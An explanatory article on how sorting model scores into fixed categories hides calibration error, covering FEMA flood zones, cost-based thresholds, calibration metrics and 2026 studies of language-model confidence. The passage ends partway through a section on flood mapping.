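# How sorting model predictions into fixed categories hides error and shifts responsibility

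## From a probability to a category

Many institutions use statistical models to estimate how likely it is that a borrower will default, a river will reach a house, or a post breaks a platform's rules. The model's output is a probability, or a score that stands in for one. The people who act on it mostly see a category such as "high risk" or "approved", because somebody has chosen a cutoff and given one label to everything above it and another to everything below. Sorting the outputs this way discards information, and the choice of cutoff involves a judgement about which mistakes are worse.

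Flood maps in the United States show this on a small scale. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) draws the official maps, and its high-risk zone covers land with at least a 1% chance of flooding in any given year. A house with a 1.1% chance is inside the zone, while the house next door, on slightly higher ground with a 0.9% chance, is outside. Only the first owner is subject to the rule, described in FEMA's *What's Your Flood Risk?*, that owners inside the zone with a government-backed mortgage must buy flood insurance, at least in communities that take part in the national insurance programme.

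If each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one flood in 30 years is 1 − (1 − p)³⁰, where p is the annual chance. That is about 28% for the first house and 24% for the second. A house exactly on the line has a 26% chance, the figure FEMA gives in *What Are Flood Maps?* for the length of a typical mortgage. The neighbours get opposite labels, although their chances differ by four percentage points. A third house, down by the river with a 10% annual chance, has a 96% chance of flooding within 30 years but gets the same label as the first.

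### Who controls each step

Somebody collects data, and a model uses it to give each case a number, called a score. A threshold is the score at which the category changes. The range between two adjacent thresholds is a band, and every case in a band gets the same category. The category leads to an action, and somebody may later review whether the category still fits.

One organisation can carry out all seven steps, but often several share them. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes an American guideline on preventing breast cancer in which the model and the threshold come from different organisations. The table compares this guideline with the flood map.

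| Step | Flood map | Breast cancer guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Data and model | FEMA's engineering studies | A risk tool from the National Cancer Institute |
| Score | Chance of a flood in a year | Chance of invasive cancer within five years |
| Threshold | 1%, a federal regulatory standard | 1.66%, from the American Society of Clinical Oncology |
| Category | Inside or outside the high-risk zone | Above or below the line for considering a preventive drug |
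| Action | The owner buys insurance, or need not | Doctor and patient decide about the drug |
| Review | FEMA, with local floodplain administrators | The society, when it revises its guideline |

The institute supplies the cancer tool, a professional society that will never meet the patient chose the 1.66% threshold, and the doctor applies it. People disagree sharply about who should choose the threshold, but that choice is separate from building the model, and some engineers now design systems to keep the two separate. *Operationalizing Fairness* describes a risk system (2026) in which operators try out different threshold policies on the scores from one fixed model, without retraining it.

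### Where the threshold comes from

There is a standard answer to the question of where the line should go, and it needs only two costs. A false positive is a case treated as risky that turns out harmless; call its cost C_FP. A false negative is a case treated as safe that turns out harmful; call its cost C_FN. For a case with probability p of harm, acting is a waste only if no harm was coming, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

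(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Elkan (2001) derived the general version of this rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Suppose a missed harm is four times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, then at a score of 0.25 the expected loss is 0.75 for acting and 1.00 for ignoring the case, so acting is better. At a score of 0.15, the expected loss is 0.85 for acting and 0.60 for ignoring the case, so ignoring it is better.

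If a missed harm is instead nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 0.10 and the case at 0.15 moves into the risky category. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed harm, the threshold rises to 0.80. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) work through this last example in *Classifier Calibration*. The model and the case's score of 0.15 are the same at every threshold.

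It can be right to act as if the less likely outcome were true. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. He supposes that refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should then refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 23%. For a $1,000 payment, the threshold is under 4%. Because the best threshold depends on the size of the payment, a bank that used the same one for every payment would make many wrong decisions.

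C_FN has to count only the harm that acting would have prevented, which is usually less than the whole harm. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, repeat numbers from the medical literature on colorectal cancer. A missed cancer counts as a loss of 100, a cancer caught early as a loss of 11, and an unnecessary procedure as a loss of 1. Catching a cancer early therefore prevents a loss of 89, so the threshold is 1/90, or about 1.1%.

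The same arithmetic can be used to work out from a threshold how the two errors are being weighed. Anyone who believes the probabilities and acts at 1.66% is treating a missed case as about 59 times as bad as a needless intervention. Acting at 1% implies a ratio of 99. Whoever set the threshold may not have considered such a ratio. FEMA describes the 1% flood as a regulatory standard, and Dominitz and Manski note that clinical guidelines commonly apply one conventional threshold to everybody, though the best threshold can differ with a patient's characteristics.

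Researchers often evaluate yes-or-no classifiers by accuracy, the share of cases a classifier gets right. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences by the measure each used for such classifiers. At two of the three, more than half used accuracy. Accuracy counts a wrong yes and a wrong no equally, so it treats a wrongful imprisonment, for example, as exactly as bad as a wrongful release.

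How much worse one error is than the other can also determine how much evidence someone needs before acting. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to the release of AI models. It treats an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. If an unsafe model would show the harm once in 100 samples on average, a clean test result justifies release only when it rests on at least 915 samples. If the rate is once in 10,000, the minimum is 92,097.

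In practice, operators also set thresholds for reasons other than costs. A platform may want stricter rules for one audience than for another. In *FlexGuard* (2026), a single moderation model scores content from 0 to 100, and the operator flags everything from 20 upwards under a strict policy, from 40 under a moderate one and from 60 under a loose one. A post that scores 50 is therefore a violation under the strict and moderate policies but not the loose one. Capacity can also determine the threshold. An agency with 200 inspectors may choose whichever threshold produces 200 inspections, and a case's category then depends partly on how bad the other cases are that week.

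The scores themselves usually don't show where the line belongs, because cases don't usually fall into two clumps with a gap between them. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), an evaluation of risky behaviour in language models, tried detection thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 and found that detection rates fell smoothly as the threshold rose, for one model from 87.4% to 49.7%. The paper uses a threshold of 0.3 and concludes that choosing one involves normative judgement about acceptable risk and does not reveal natural categories. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same at every threshold, so a comparison between models depends less on an arbitrary threshold than a statement that any one of them is "risky".

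### Calibration and resolution

The cost rule gives the right answer only if events given a score of 20% happen about 20% of the time. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues explain it with the UK Met Office's account of its rain forecasts. A dry day does not make an 80% forecast of rain wrong, but over a long run of days with that forecast, it should rain on about 80% of them. Nobody can check calibration on a single case, and small samples provide little evidence. In a set of 123 forecasts from 1920 that the same survey reprints, the forecaster put the chance of rain between 40% and 49% on 15 days, and it rained on eight of them, or 53%. The forecasts look slightly too low, but if one of those eight days had been dry, the rate would have been 47%, within the forecast range.

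Calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. In a hypothetical 100-day period, the weather is settled on 50 days and unsettled on the other 50. It rains on five of the settled days and 25 of the unsettled ones. Three forecasters cover the period.

| Forecaster | Settled days | Unsettled days | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
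| Ben | 10% | 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Cal | 30% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Ann forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day because it rains on 30 days in 100. Her calibration is perfect, but her forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) makes the same point about forecasts that never vary. Ann lacks resolution, the ability to separate cases whose true risks differ. Cal separates the days as well as Ben does but sets every probability 20 percentage points too high.

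The last column holds the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. Lower is better. The score splits into three parts, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability here is the average squared calibration gap (0.2², or 0.04, for Cal). Resolution measures how far the observed frequency in each group of forecasts is from the overall frequency. Uncertainty depends only on the weather, and with rain on 30% of days it is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Ann and Cal have the same total for opposite reasons. Anyone with Cal's record can correct his forecasts by subtracting 20 points from each, but Ann's record contains nothing that could be used to improve hers.

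Sorting scores into categories makes a forecaster like Ben somewhat more like Ann, because cases with different risks get the same label. It also makes calibration impossible to judge unless we know what probability each label stands for. *Forecast verification*, a guide by the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), gives a made-up year of yes-or-no rain forecasts. The forecaster said "rain" on 120 days, and it rained on 82 of them (68%). It also rained on 23 of the 245 "no rain" days (about 9%). The labels clearly separate wet days from dry ones, but the forecaster was badly overconfident if "rain" meant a 90% chance and a bit too cautious if it meant 60%.

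If a category has no stated probability, no one can show that it is miscalibrated, however poor the probabilities behind it are. An overseer (anyone responsible for checking a model or its use) can still count hits and misses, but has no stated probability to compare with the 68%. Even when probabilities are stated, wide bands can hide calibration error. FEMA's zone is a partial exception because it has a stated minimum of 1% a year, but the label would be equally correct whether the annual chance of a home there flooding was 1% or 8%.

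Some calibration error is unavoidable, which makes it harder to choose a threshold. Rothblum and Yona imagine a treatment whose benefit to someone who needs it is 19 times its harm to someone who doesn't, which puts the threshold for treatment at a risk of 0.05. If the model is calibrated, a patient with a predicted risk of 0.04 should go untreated. But if the model might be underestimating the risk, leaving the patient untreated could be the much more harmful mistake. They show that when benefit and harm are this unequal, the threshold that limits the worst case is below 0.05. Someone who sets the threshold without knowing anything about the model's errors can't make that adjustment.

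### When the category depends on history

Some systems use two thresholds for the same boundary, so the same score can lead to either category. Suppose a case enters "high" when its score reaches 0.30 and leaves only when the score falls to 0.20. One case starts at 0.35, improves to 0.25 and stays "high". Another starts at 0.10, worsens to 0.25 and stays "low". The two cases now have the same score, and their labels differ only because their earlier scores did.

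This is hysteresis, a term from physics for systems whose response depends on the order in which conditions occur. In a classification system, it means that the evidence needed to enter a category differs from the evidence needed to leave it. This is useful because, with a single line at 0.25, a case whose score moves between 0.23 and 0.27 would change category at every other review, and each change may mean a new contract or legal status. *Optimal automation under overdispersed discrete risk* (2025) gives an economic version of this argument, in which switching has a fixed cost and the best policy is to change nothing until conditions cross a boundary some distance away.

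The United Nations deliberately sets different thresholds for joining and leaving its list of least developed countries. The score is an index, not a probability, but the mechanism is the same. A country meets the human assets test for joining at 60 or below and the test for leaving at 66 or above, according to the UN Committee for Development Policy's *Review of the least developed country criteria* (2023). A country at 63 meets neither, so on that measure it stays where it was. To join, a country must meet all three criteria at a single review. To leave, it must normally meet two of the three at two consecutive reviews, which are three years apart. Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania first met the criteria for leaving in March 2024, according to the United Nations' *Previous Triennial Reviews and Graduation Decisions*, and the committee will consider their cases in 2027. At the same review, it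 found that Angola, Timor-Leste and Zambia no longer met those criteria. If countries could leave after meeting the criteria once, some might have had to be put back on the list.

Category persistence occurs when a category stays in force after the evidence has changed because nobody has reviewed it. From outside, it can look the same as a rule keeping the category in place. A probable example comes from the Red List, the international register of threatened species. Mongabay's *study highlights dangers of declaring conservation success too soon* (2025) describes the woylie, a small Australian marsupial that moved from "endangered" to a lower-risk category in 1996. Its population fell by 90% soon afterwards, but the Red List didn't move it to "critically endangered" until 2008. The dates alone don't prove that nobody was reviewing the listing, but no rule required the woylie to stay in a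 lower-risk category through a collapse of that size.

A fresh review shows whether a case is still labelled "high" because of hysteresis or persistence. Under hysteresis, a case that has improved to 0.25 stays "high" after the review, because the rule requires the probability to fall to 0.20 before the label changes. If the cause is persistence, the review changes the label. The difference matters when assigning blame, because whoever set the thresholds chose hysteresis and can defend it, while persistence mostly comes from neglect or a shortage of staff and data.

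### Why institutions use categories anyway

Frank Harrell, a biostatistician, thinks most of this is avoidable. In *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), he argues that a classifier makes the decision too early, instead of letting the person who has to live with the result weigh the consequences. He would rather know the chance of rain and decide for himself whether to take an umbrella. He also disputes that doctors must eventually decide yes or no, since they can often order another test, or start a low dose and reconsider.

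Harrell is right about the umbrella, but many institutional decisions allow only a few actions. A lender either demands flood insurance or doesn't, and a platform leaves a post up or takes it down. A continuous score has to be turned into one of these actions, and a category is a name for the action. Harrell's point about further tests then becomes an argument about how many categories to have. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) uses two thresholds, which create a category for each of three actions. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests first between the two, and treats above the upper one.

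People also need to know in advance how they will be treated. A family can look up a house's flood zone before making an offer, and two clerks who apply the same cutoff to the same score will reach the same answer. If officials weighed the consequences afresh in each case, their decisions might fit individual cases better, but applicants would find them much harder to predict or appeal. Officials' sympathies would also have more influence.

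Categories are easy to apply and audit. The lender's clerk only needs to read a map, not understand river hydraulics. An auditor can go through a year of loans and confirm that every borrower who had to buy insurance did so. This is a useful check, but it only shows that the lender applied the category correctly. Checking the 1.1% itself would take flood records from a large number of houses over many years.

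## How grouping predictions into bands hides calibration error

The standard measure of miscalibration itself relies on bands. An exact score such as 0.2237 may occur only once in a dataset, so there is no frequency to compare it with. Evaluators therefore sort predictions into ranges, which they call bins, and compare averages within each one. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

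ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |o_b − p_b|.

N is the total number of cases, n_b is the number in bin b, p_b is the average prediction in that bin, and o_b is the share of its cases in which the event happened. ECE is the average gap between p_b and o_b across bins, weighted by bin size.

Suppose a lender predicts defaults on 1,000 loans and checks the predictions in three bins.

| Bin | Loans | Average prediction | Share that defaulted | Gap | Gap × share of loans |
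|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 600 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 300 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.007 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.031, so the mean prediction in a bin is off by about three percentage points on average. Individual predictions could be further off, because a bin's mean can be right even when every prediction in it is wrong.

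### A band that looks perfect

Suppose 200 cases fall in a band from 0.2 to 0.4. The model gives 100 of them a probability of 0.22, and the event happens in 38. It gives the other 100 a probability of 0.38, and the event happens in 22. The average prediction is 0.30, and so is the event rate (60 of 200). If the whole band is one bin, the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Yet each group's prediction differs from its event rate by 0.16, and the group with the lower scores has the higher risk. Splitting the band into two bins at 0.30 would give an ECE of 0.16.

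A mistake like this can cause large losses. Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 3 and a missed harm a loss of 7, so the best threshold for acting is 0.30. Someone who trusts the scores acts on the 100 cases at 0.38, of which 78 are false alarms, and ignores the 100 cases at 0.22, of which 38 turn out harmful. The total loss is 78 × 3 + 38 × 7 = 500. Acting on all 200 cases, or on none, would give a loss of 420, so users would do better without the model even though its ECE is zero. Acting only on the cases at 0.22, the riskier group, would give a loss of 340.

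The Brier score reflects the error that grouping hides, because it compares each prediction with its own outcome. These predictions have a Brier score of 0.229, which is worse than the 0.210 for a forecaster who gives every case 0.30.

A model trained on relevant data is unlikely to produce an exact reversal, but its errors can easily cancel in part. An overconfident model's low scores are too low and its high scores are too high, and a wide middle bin averages the two errors.

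### Binning never raises the measured error

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, leaving sampling noise aside, binning can lower a model's measured calibration error but never raise it. Their proof uses Jensen's inequality, which here concerns the order of averaging and taking absolute values. In the reversed band, half the gaps are +0.16 and half are −0.16, so the absolute value of their average is zero, while the average of their absolute values is 0.16. Binning averages first, so gaps of opposite sign cancel. Splitting a bin in two can undo some of this cancellation and raise the measured error, but it can't lower it. If the gaps within every bin have the same sign, nothing cancels and the binned ECE is exact.

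Errors within a bin can cancel almost completely. For any fixed set of bins, Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the model's scores all lie very close to 0.5. Within each bin, the event always happens at the lower scores and never at the higher ones, with the dividing point chosen so that the share of events equals the average score. The binned error is therefore zero. But at any single score the event is either certain or impossible, so a prediction of about 0.5 is off by about 0.5, and the true error is at least 0.49. Real models don't behave like this, but the example shows that no fixed set of bins is guaranteed to reveal most of the error.

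They then tested a real image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier named the right object 64.3% of the time. They recalibrated it on 20,000 images, used 5,000 more to choose bins with equal numbers of images, and measured its error on another 25,000. With 15 bins, the number used in an influential 2017 paper, the measured error was about 0.02. Finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that. These figures are root-mean-square gaps, not average gaps, but the proof covers both. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, the root-mean-square error also rose with the number of bins, but the results were too noisy to show whether the average gap did too.

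These tests describe measurement as of 2019, and researchers now choose bins in several ways. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin and derives the number of bins from the sample size, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 questions. Putting equal numbers in each bin avoids the nearly empty bins that are common when a model is confident about nearly everything.

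Adding bins indefinitely doesn't work either, because when each bin holds few cases, chance can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a formula for this effect in a perfectly calibrated model whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 200 cases in 20 bins, or about ten per bin, chance alone produces an average squared gap of 1/60 between predicted and observed rates, the same as if the model were really off by 13 percentage points everywhere. With 20,000 cases in the same 20 bins, the equivalent error falls to about 1.3 points.

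Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from meteorology that subtracts the expected noise in each bin. They prove that, with this correction, the amount of data needed to estimate calibration error grows in proportion to the square root of the number of bins, rather than to the number itself. Going from 25 bins to 100 then takes about twice as much data instead of four times as much.

No correction solves the problem completely. If a model's scores vary continuously around 0.5, any method of estimating the squared error will be wrong by at least 0.125 on average for some pattern of outcomes, however large the sample. Chatterjee and Barber adapt this result from earlier work. Anyone who reports a calibration error for such a model is therefore assuming that the true frequencies don't vary wildly between neighbouring scores. This assumption is usually reasonable, but the data can't confirm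 it.

### Models that give only a few scores

If a model can only give scores of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6, each score recurs many times, and an auditor can count how often the event follows it. This is the best technical argument for coarse outputs, and it comes from the same 2019 paper. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) prove something close to the converse, that a recalibration method that can guarantee an ECE approaching zero for any data must produce effectively few distinct scores.

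Merging forecasts into bands reduces resolution. For example, merging Ben's two rain forecasts, 10% and 50%, would leave him with Ann's constant 30%. The loss depends on the width of the band. If the scores are calibrated and spread evenly over a band of width w, replacing them with their average raises the Brier score by w²/12, which is about 0.0033 for a band 0.2 wide and 0.00003 for one 0.02 wide. Fifty narrow bands would barely reduce accuracy, but five wide ones might reduce it enough to matter.

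Narrow bands need more data. The simplest method, histogram binning, replaces each score with the frequency observed in its bin, and it needs data in proportion to the number of bins. Kumar and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve to all the data, then replace each score with the curve's average over its bin. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 recalibration images and 100 bins per class, their method had 35% less calibration error than histogram binning.

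### The label's error and the score's error

An institution that publishes a category but keeps the score private has two sets of predictions, each with its own calibration error. In the reversed band, the label "about 30%" is correct because 30% of the cases with that label turn out harmful. The errors in the scores don't mislead someone who sees only the label and treats all 200 cases alike.

The score's error starts to matter when somebody uses the score, perhaps to decide which cases in the band to inspect first. It also matters when the threshold setter splits the band. If the split is at 0.30, the cases in the new "20–30%" band have a true rate of 38% and those in the "30–40%" band have a true rate of 22%, so both labels are wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

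Labels can also be in the right order when the numbers attached to them are wrong. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) discusses a system in Wisconsin's public schools that predicts whether a pupil will graduate on time. Officials sort the predictions into high, medium and low risk of dropping out. The individual scores are miscalibrated, and the average score within a category doesn't match its graduation rate. But pupils in the high-risk category graduate less often than the others. An official could sensibly use the labels to decide whom to help first, but averaging the scores would give a wrong forecast of how many pupils will graduate.

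### How much a decision loses

Forecasts with a low ECE can still lead to very bad decisions, as in the reversed band, and forecasts with a high ECE can be harmless. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain on half the days and 60% on the rest. It rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, so the ECE is 0.20. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 50% loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts wouldn't change their decisions. Someone with a 30% threshold would take an umbrella on all the 40% days, when the true chance of rain is only 20%.

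Their measure, Calibration Decision Loss, is the most that correcting the predictions could add to the average payoff of any decision-maker who takes them at face value. They limit payoffs to between 0 and 1 to give the measure a fixed scale. The loss always lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE, so for this forecaster it is between 0.04 and 0.40. Because it is a maximum over all possible decisions, it limits how much users can lose even when the modeller doesn't know their thresholds, but a user with one known threshold may lose much less.

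Some other measures are less useful for decisions. One of them, the distance from calibration, is the average amount by which predictions would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. It is appealing because it is stable, meaning that a tiny change in the scores can't change it much. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) shows that a measure with this stability can miss errors that matter for decisions. In its example, a forecaster gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half the days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the others, when it always does. Moving every forecast by a hundredth of a percentage point would make them perfectly calibrated, so the distance is close to zero, even though anyone who uses a threshold of 50% gets every day wrong.

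In their survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) list four properties people want in a calibration measure. It should support simple decisions, be practical to estimate, be stable under small changes, and extend beyond yes-or-no outcomes. They argue that expected calibration error (ECE) has only the first property and that no known measure has all four.

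Rossellini and colleagues aim for a compromise, a measure that is both testable, meaning that a finite sample can estimate it reliably, and actionable, meaning that a low value guarantees something about decisions. For every possible interval of scores, their Cutoff Calibration Error adds up outcome minus prediction over the cases inside, divides by the total number of cases, and ignores the sign. The largest result is the error. In the reversed band, the interval from 0.2 to 0.4 gives zero, but the interval from 0.2 to 0.3 gives 0.08, because it contains half the cases and their predictions are too low by 0.16 on average. The measure doesn't require choosing the right bins in advance. Very narrow intervals, where estimates would be noisy, contain few cases and so can contribute little.

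The guarantee applies to people who act when a score passes a threshold. Reinterpreting the scores in any way that keeps their order, such as treating every 0.4 as 0.3, can't reduce the average loss by more than twice the Cutoff Calibration Error. Losses are scaled so that the loss from a false alarm and the loss from a missed harm add up to 1. Acting on the reversed scores gives an average loss of 0.25 per case, and treating everybody alike gives 0.21. That reduction of 0.04 is within the guaranteed limit of 0.16.

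ECE has a stronger guarantee than Cutoff Calibration Error, because it also covers reinterpretations that change the order of the scores, such as swapping the two groups. Rossellini and colleagues think this is too strict, since nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Their argument is persuasive for a rule with one threshold, but the weaker guarantee doesn't cover everything that could be learned from the scores. If errors change sign often enough along the scale, Cutoff Calibration Error can be near zero while ECE is large.

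In 100 simulations with a threshold of 0.35, a simple model was made increasingly wrong about the shape of the risk. Avoidable losses were small when ECE or the Cutoff Calibration Error was low, but often not when the distance from calibration was low. The choice of measure also affects how to repair a model. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising staircase to the data, has a proven limit on the Cutoff Calibration Error that remains. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, can leave a substantial error however much data there is, because the true relationship may have another shape.

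### Comparing neighbours instead of bins

Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure called rankECE that has no bins to choose. It sorts the cases by score and takes the difference between outcome (1 or 0) and prediction for each one. Each difference is multiplied by the next one in the list:

rankECE = (1/n) × Σ (y_i − p_i)(y_{i+1} − p_{i+1}).

Neighbours in the list have almost the same score. If the model is calibrated, their differences (outcome minus prediction) are unrelated, and the products of neighbouring differences average out to zero. If the predictions are too low in some part of the scale, both differences tend to be positive there, and if the predictions are too high, both tend to be negative, so the products are positive on average in either case. In the reversed band, if the scores within each group vary very slightly, the average product is about 0.16², or 0.0256, in both groups,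 so errors of opposite sign no longer cancel.

RankECE estimates the squared ECE, and on average it never exceeds the true value. The difference is small unless the model's errors fluctuate very rapidly along the scale. In one of the paper's examples, the predictions alternate between 0.2 too high and 0.2 too low over 25 cycles, so the true squared ECE is 0.04. With 10,000 cases, rankECE would average at least 0.038. The binned version with ten bins would be at most 0.016, even with unlimited data.

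Chatterjee and Barber also tested rankECE on four existing models that judge whether an Amazon review is positive. They compared estimates from samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews with a reference value from 50,000. Because the true error can't be observed, the reference was itself a binned estimate, corrected for noise. RankECE was closer to the reference than the binned estimates were. Ten bins worked well for two of the models but gave inconsistent results for the other two, and one bin for every 20 reviews always gave too high an estimate. Like ECE, rankECE doesn't show whether a model's predictions are too high or too low.

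### What studies of language models found in 2026

Developers of language models rarely publish any of these figures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of tests, but none reported calibration, though the earlier GPT-4 report did. They describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed some cases.

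Independent researchers have filled part of the gap, mostly by asking models to state how likely their answers are to be right. For *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models each of 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions three times. A human volunteer with internet access also answered the questions, with one minute for each. The researchers ranked the results by Brier score because ECE depends on the choice of bins, but they also reported ECE with ten bins.

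| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Accuracy also affects the Brier score, so the ranking doesn't measure calibration alone. A model that gave its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer would score about 0.18 at Opus 4.6's accuracy and 0.14 at Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The two models tie, but compared with that baseline, Opus 4.6's confidence ratings improved its score by about 0.08 and Gemini's by about 0.04.

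Small differences in the ECE column mean little. With 200 questions and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model whose scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1 would get an ECE of about 0.07 by chance. This is only a rough guide because real models' scores are not spread evenly, but it is a good reason not to treat the difference between 0.067 and 0.076 as meaningful. Flash-Lite's ECE of 0.344 is far too large to be due to chance.

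Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, show that the choice of bins can change which model appears better calibrated. They compared 19 language models with Jev, a cheaper commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer, on tasks such as labelling texts by political ideology or politeness. With 15 bins of equal width, the median expected calibration error (ECE) over 15 tasks was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.157 for Jev. With equal numbers of cases in each bin, Sonnet 5's error was slightly higher than Jev's, but Opus 5's was still lower, as it was under every binning they tried.

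A median also hides failures on individual tasks, and Jev's calibration on one task was little evidence of its calibration on another. When Jev classified empathy in peer-support conversations, it gave at least 90% confidence to 78% of the items. It was right on 38% of those, about the same as its accuracy on the whole task. But on a task about Indian English dialect, where Ibrahim and Zaki had expected trouble, its ECE was 0.063, the lowest of the 22 models in the main comparison.

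In other studies the choice of bins did not change the conclusion. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested the confidence scores of Laya, a small open model, under five binning rules. The calibration error of the original scores ranged from 0.133 to 0.156. With equal-width bins it rose steadily as the number of bins went from 5 to 20, as expected, because narrower bins let fewer errors cancel and make each bin's estimate noisier. The better of two recalibration methods reduced the error to between 0.065 and 0.091, and the original scores and the two recalibrated sets ranked in the same order under every rule. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* also reports the same conclusions under other binning rules with 500 or more questions. The number of bins can easily change which of two similar results looks better, but it is unlikely to reverse a large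 improvement on the same data.

Better bins wouldn't help when calibration error is low because the predictions stay close to the base rate. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three sources of confidence on the same 842 questions. The models answered about 28% of them correctly.

| Source of confidence | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
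|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| A probe of its internal state | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between its answers | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score, so someone choosing a source of confidence by ECE alone would have picked the least useful one. After recalibration, it stayed close to the overall success rate and never rose above 50% in nine of the ten groups of results. Like Ann's forecasts, it was rarely far wrong but did little to separate good answers from bad ones. Agreement between answers had about twice the ECE but separated them much better.

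Stated confidence also tends to be grouped before anyone bins it. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 different values. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. This leaves most bins nearly empty, which makes ECE unreliable, but the common values are easy to check without bins. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right 85% of the time when it did.

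When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 0 to 20 instead, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in all six models, and in a seventh they added as a check. A scale from 0 to 5 was worse than every finer scale for every model.

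## Flood zones in the United States

An American flood map usually shows a homeowner only whether a property is inside FEMA's high-risk zone, not the property's own chance of flooding. The zone, formally the Special Flood Hazard Area, covers land with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. Many maps also shade a second band, where the annual chance is between 0.2% and 1%, but the federal insurance requirement doesn't apply there.

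### From a river to a boundary

The National Academies' *Inland Flooding* explains that engineers calculate the edge of a 1% flood one stretch of river at a time. They cannot trace it from old photographs because the country has no national archive of past flood outlines.

Engineers first estimate the discharge, the amount of water passing each second at the peak of a flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any year. In about 30% of detailed studies, they fit a statistical curve to the yearly peaks at a river gauge. In about half, they simulate the runoff from a storm, and in the rest they use a regression equation that predicts the discharge mainly from the area of land draining into the river. A hydraulic model then converts the discharge into a water level, called the base flood elevation, at a series of cross-sections of the valley. The engineers extend each level sideways until it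 meets the ground and join the meeting points with a smooth line.

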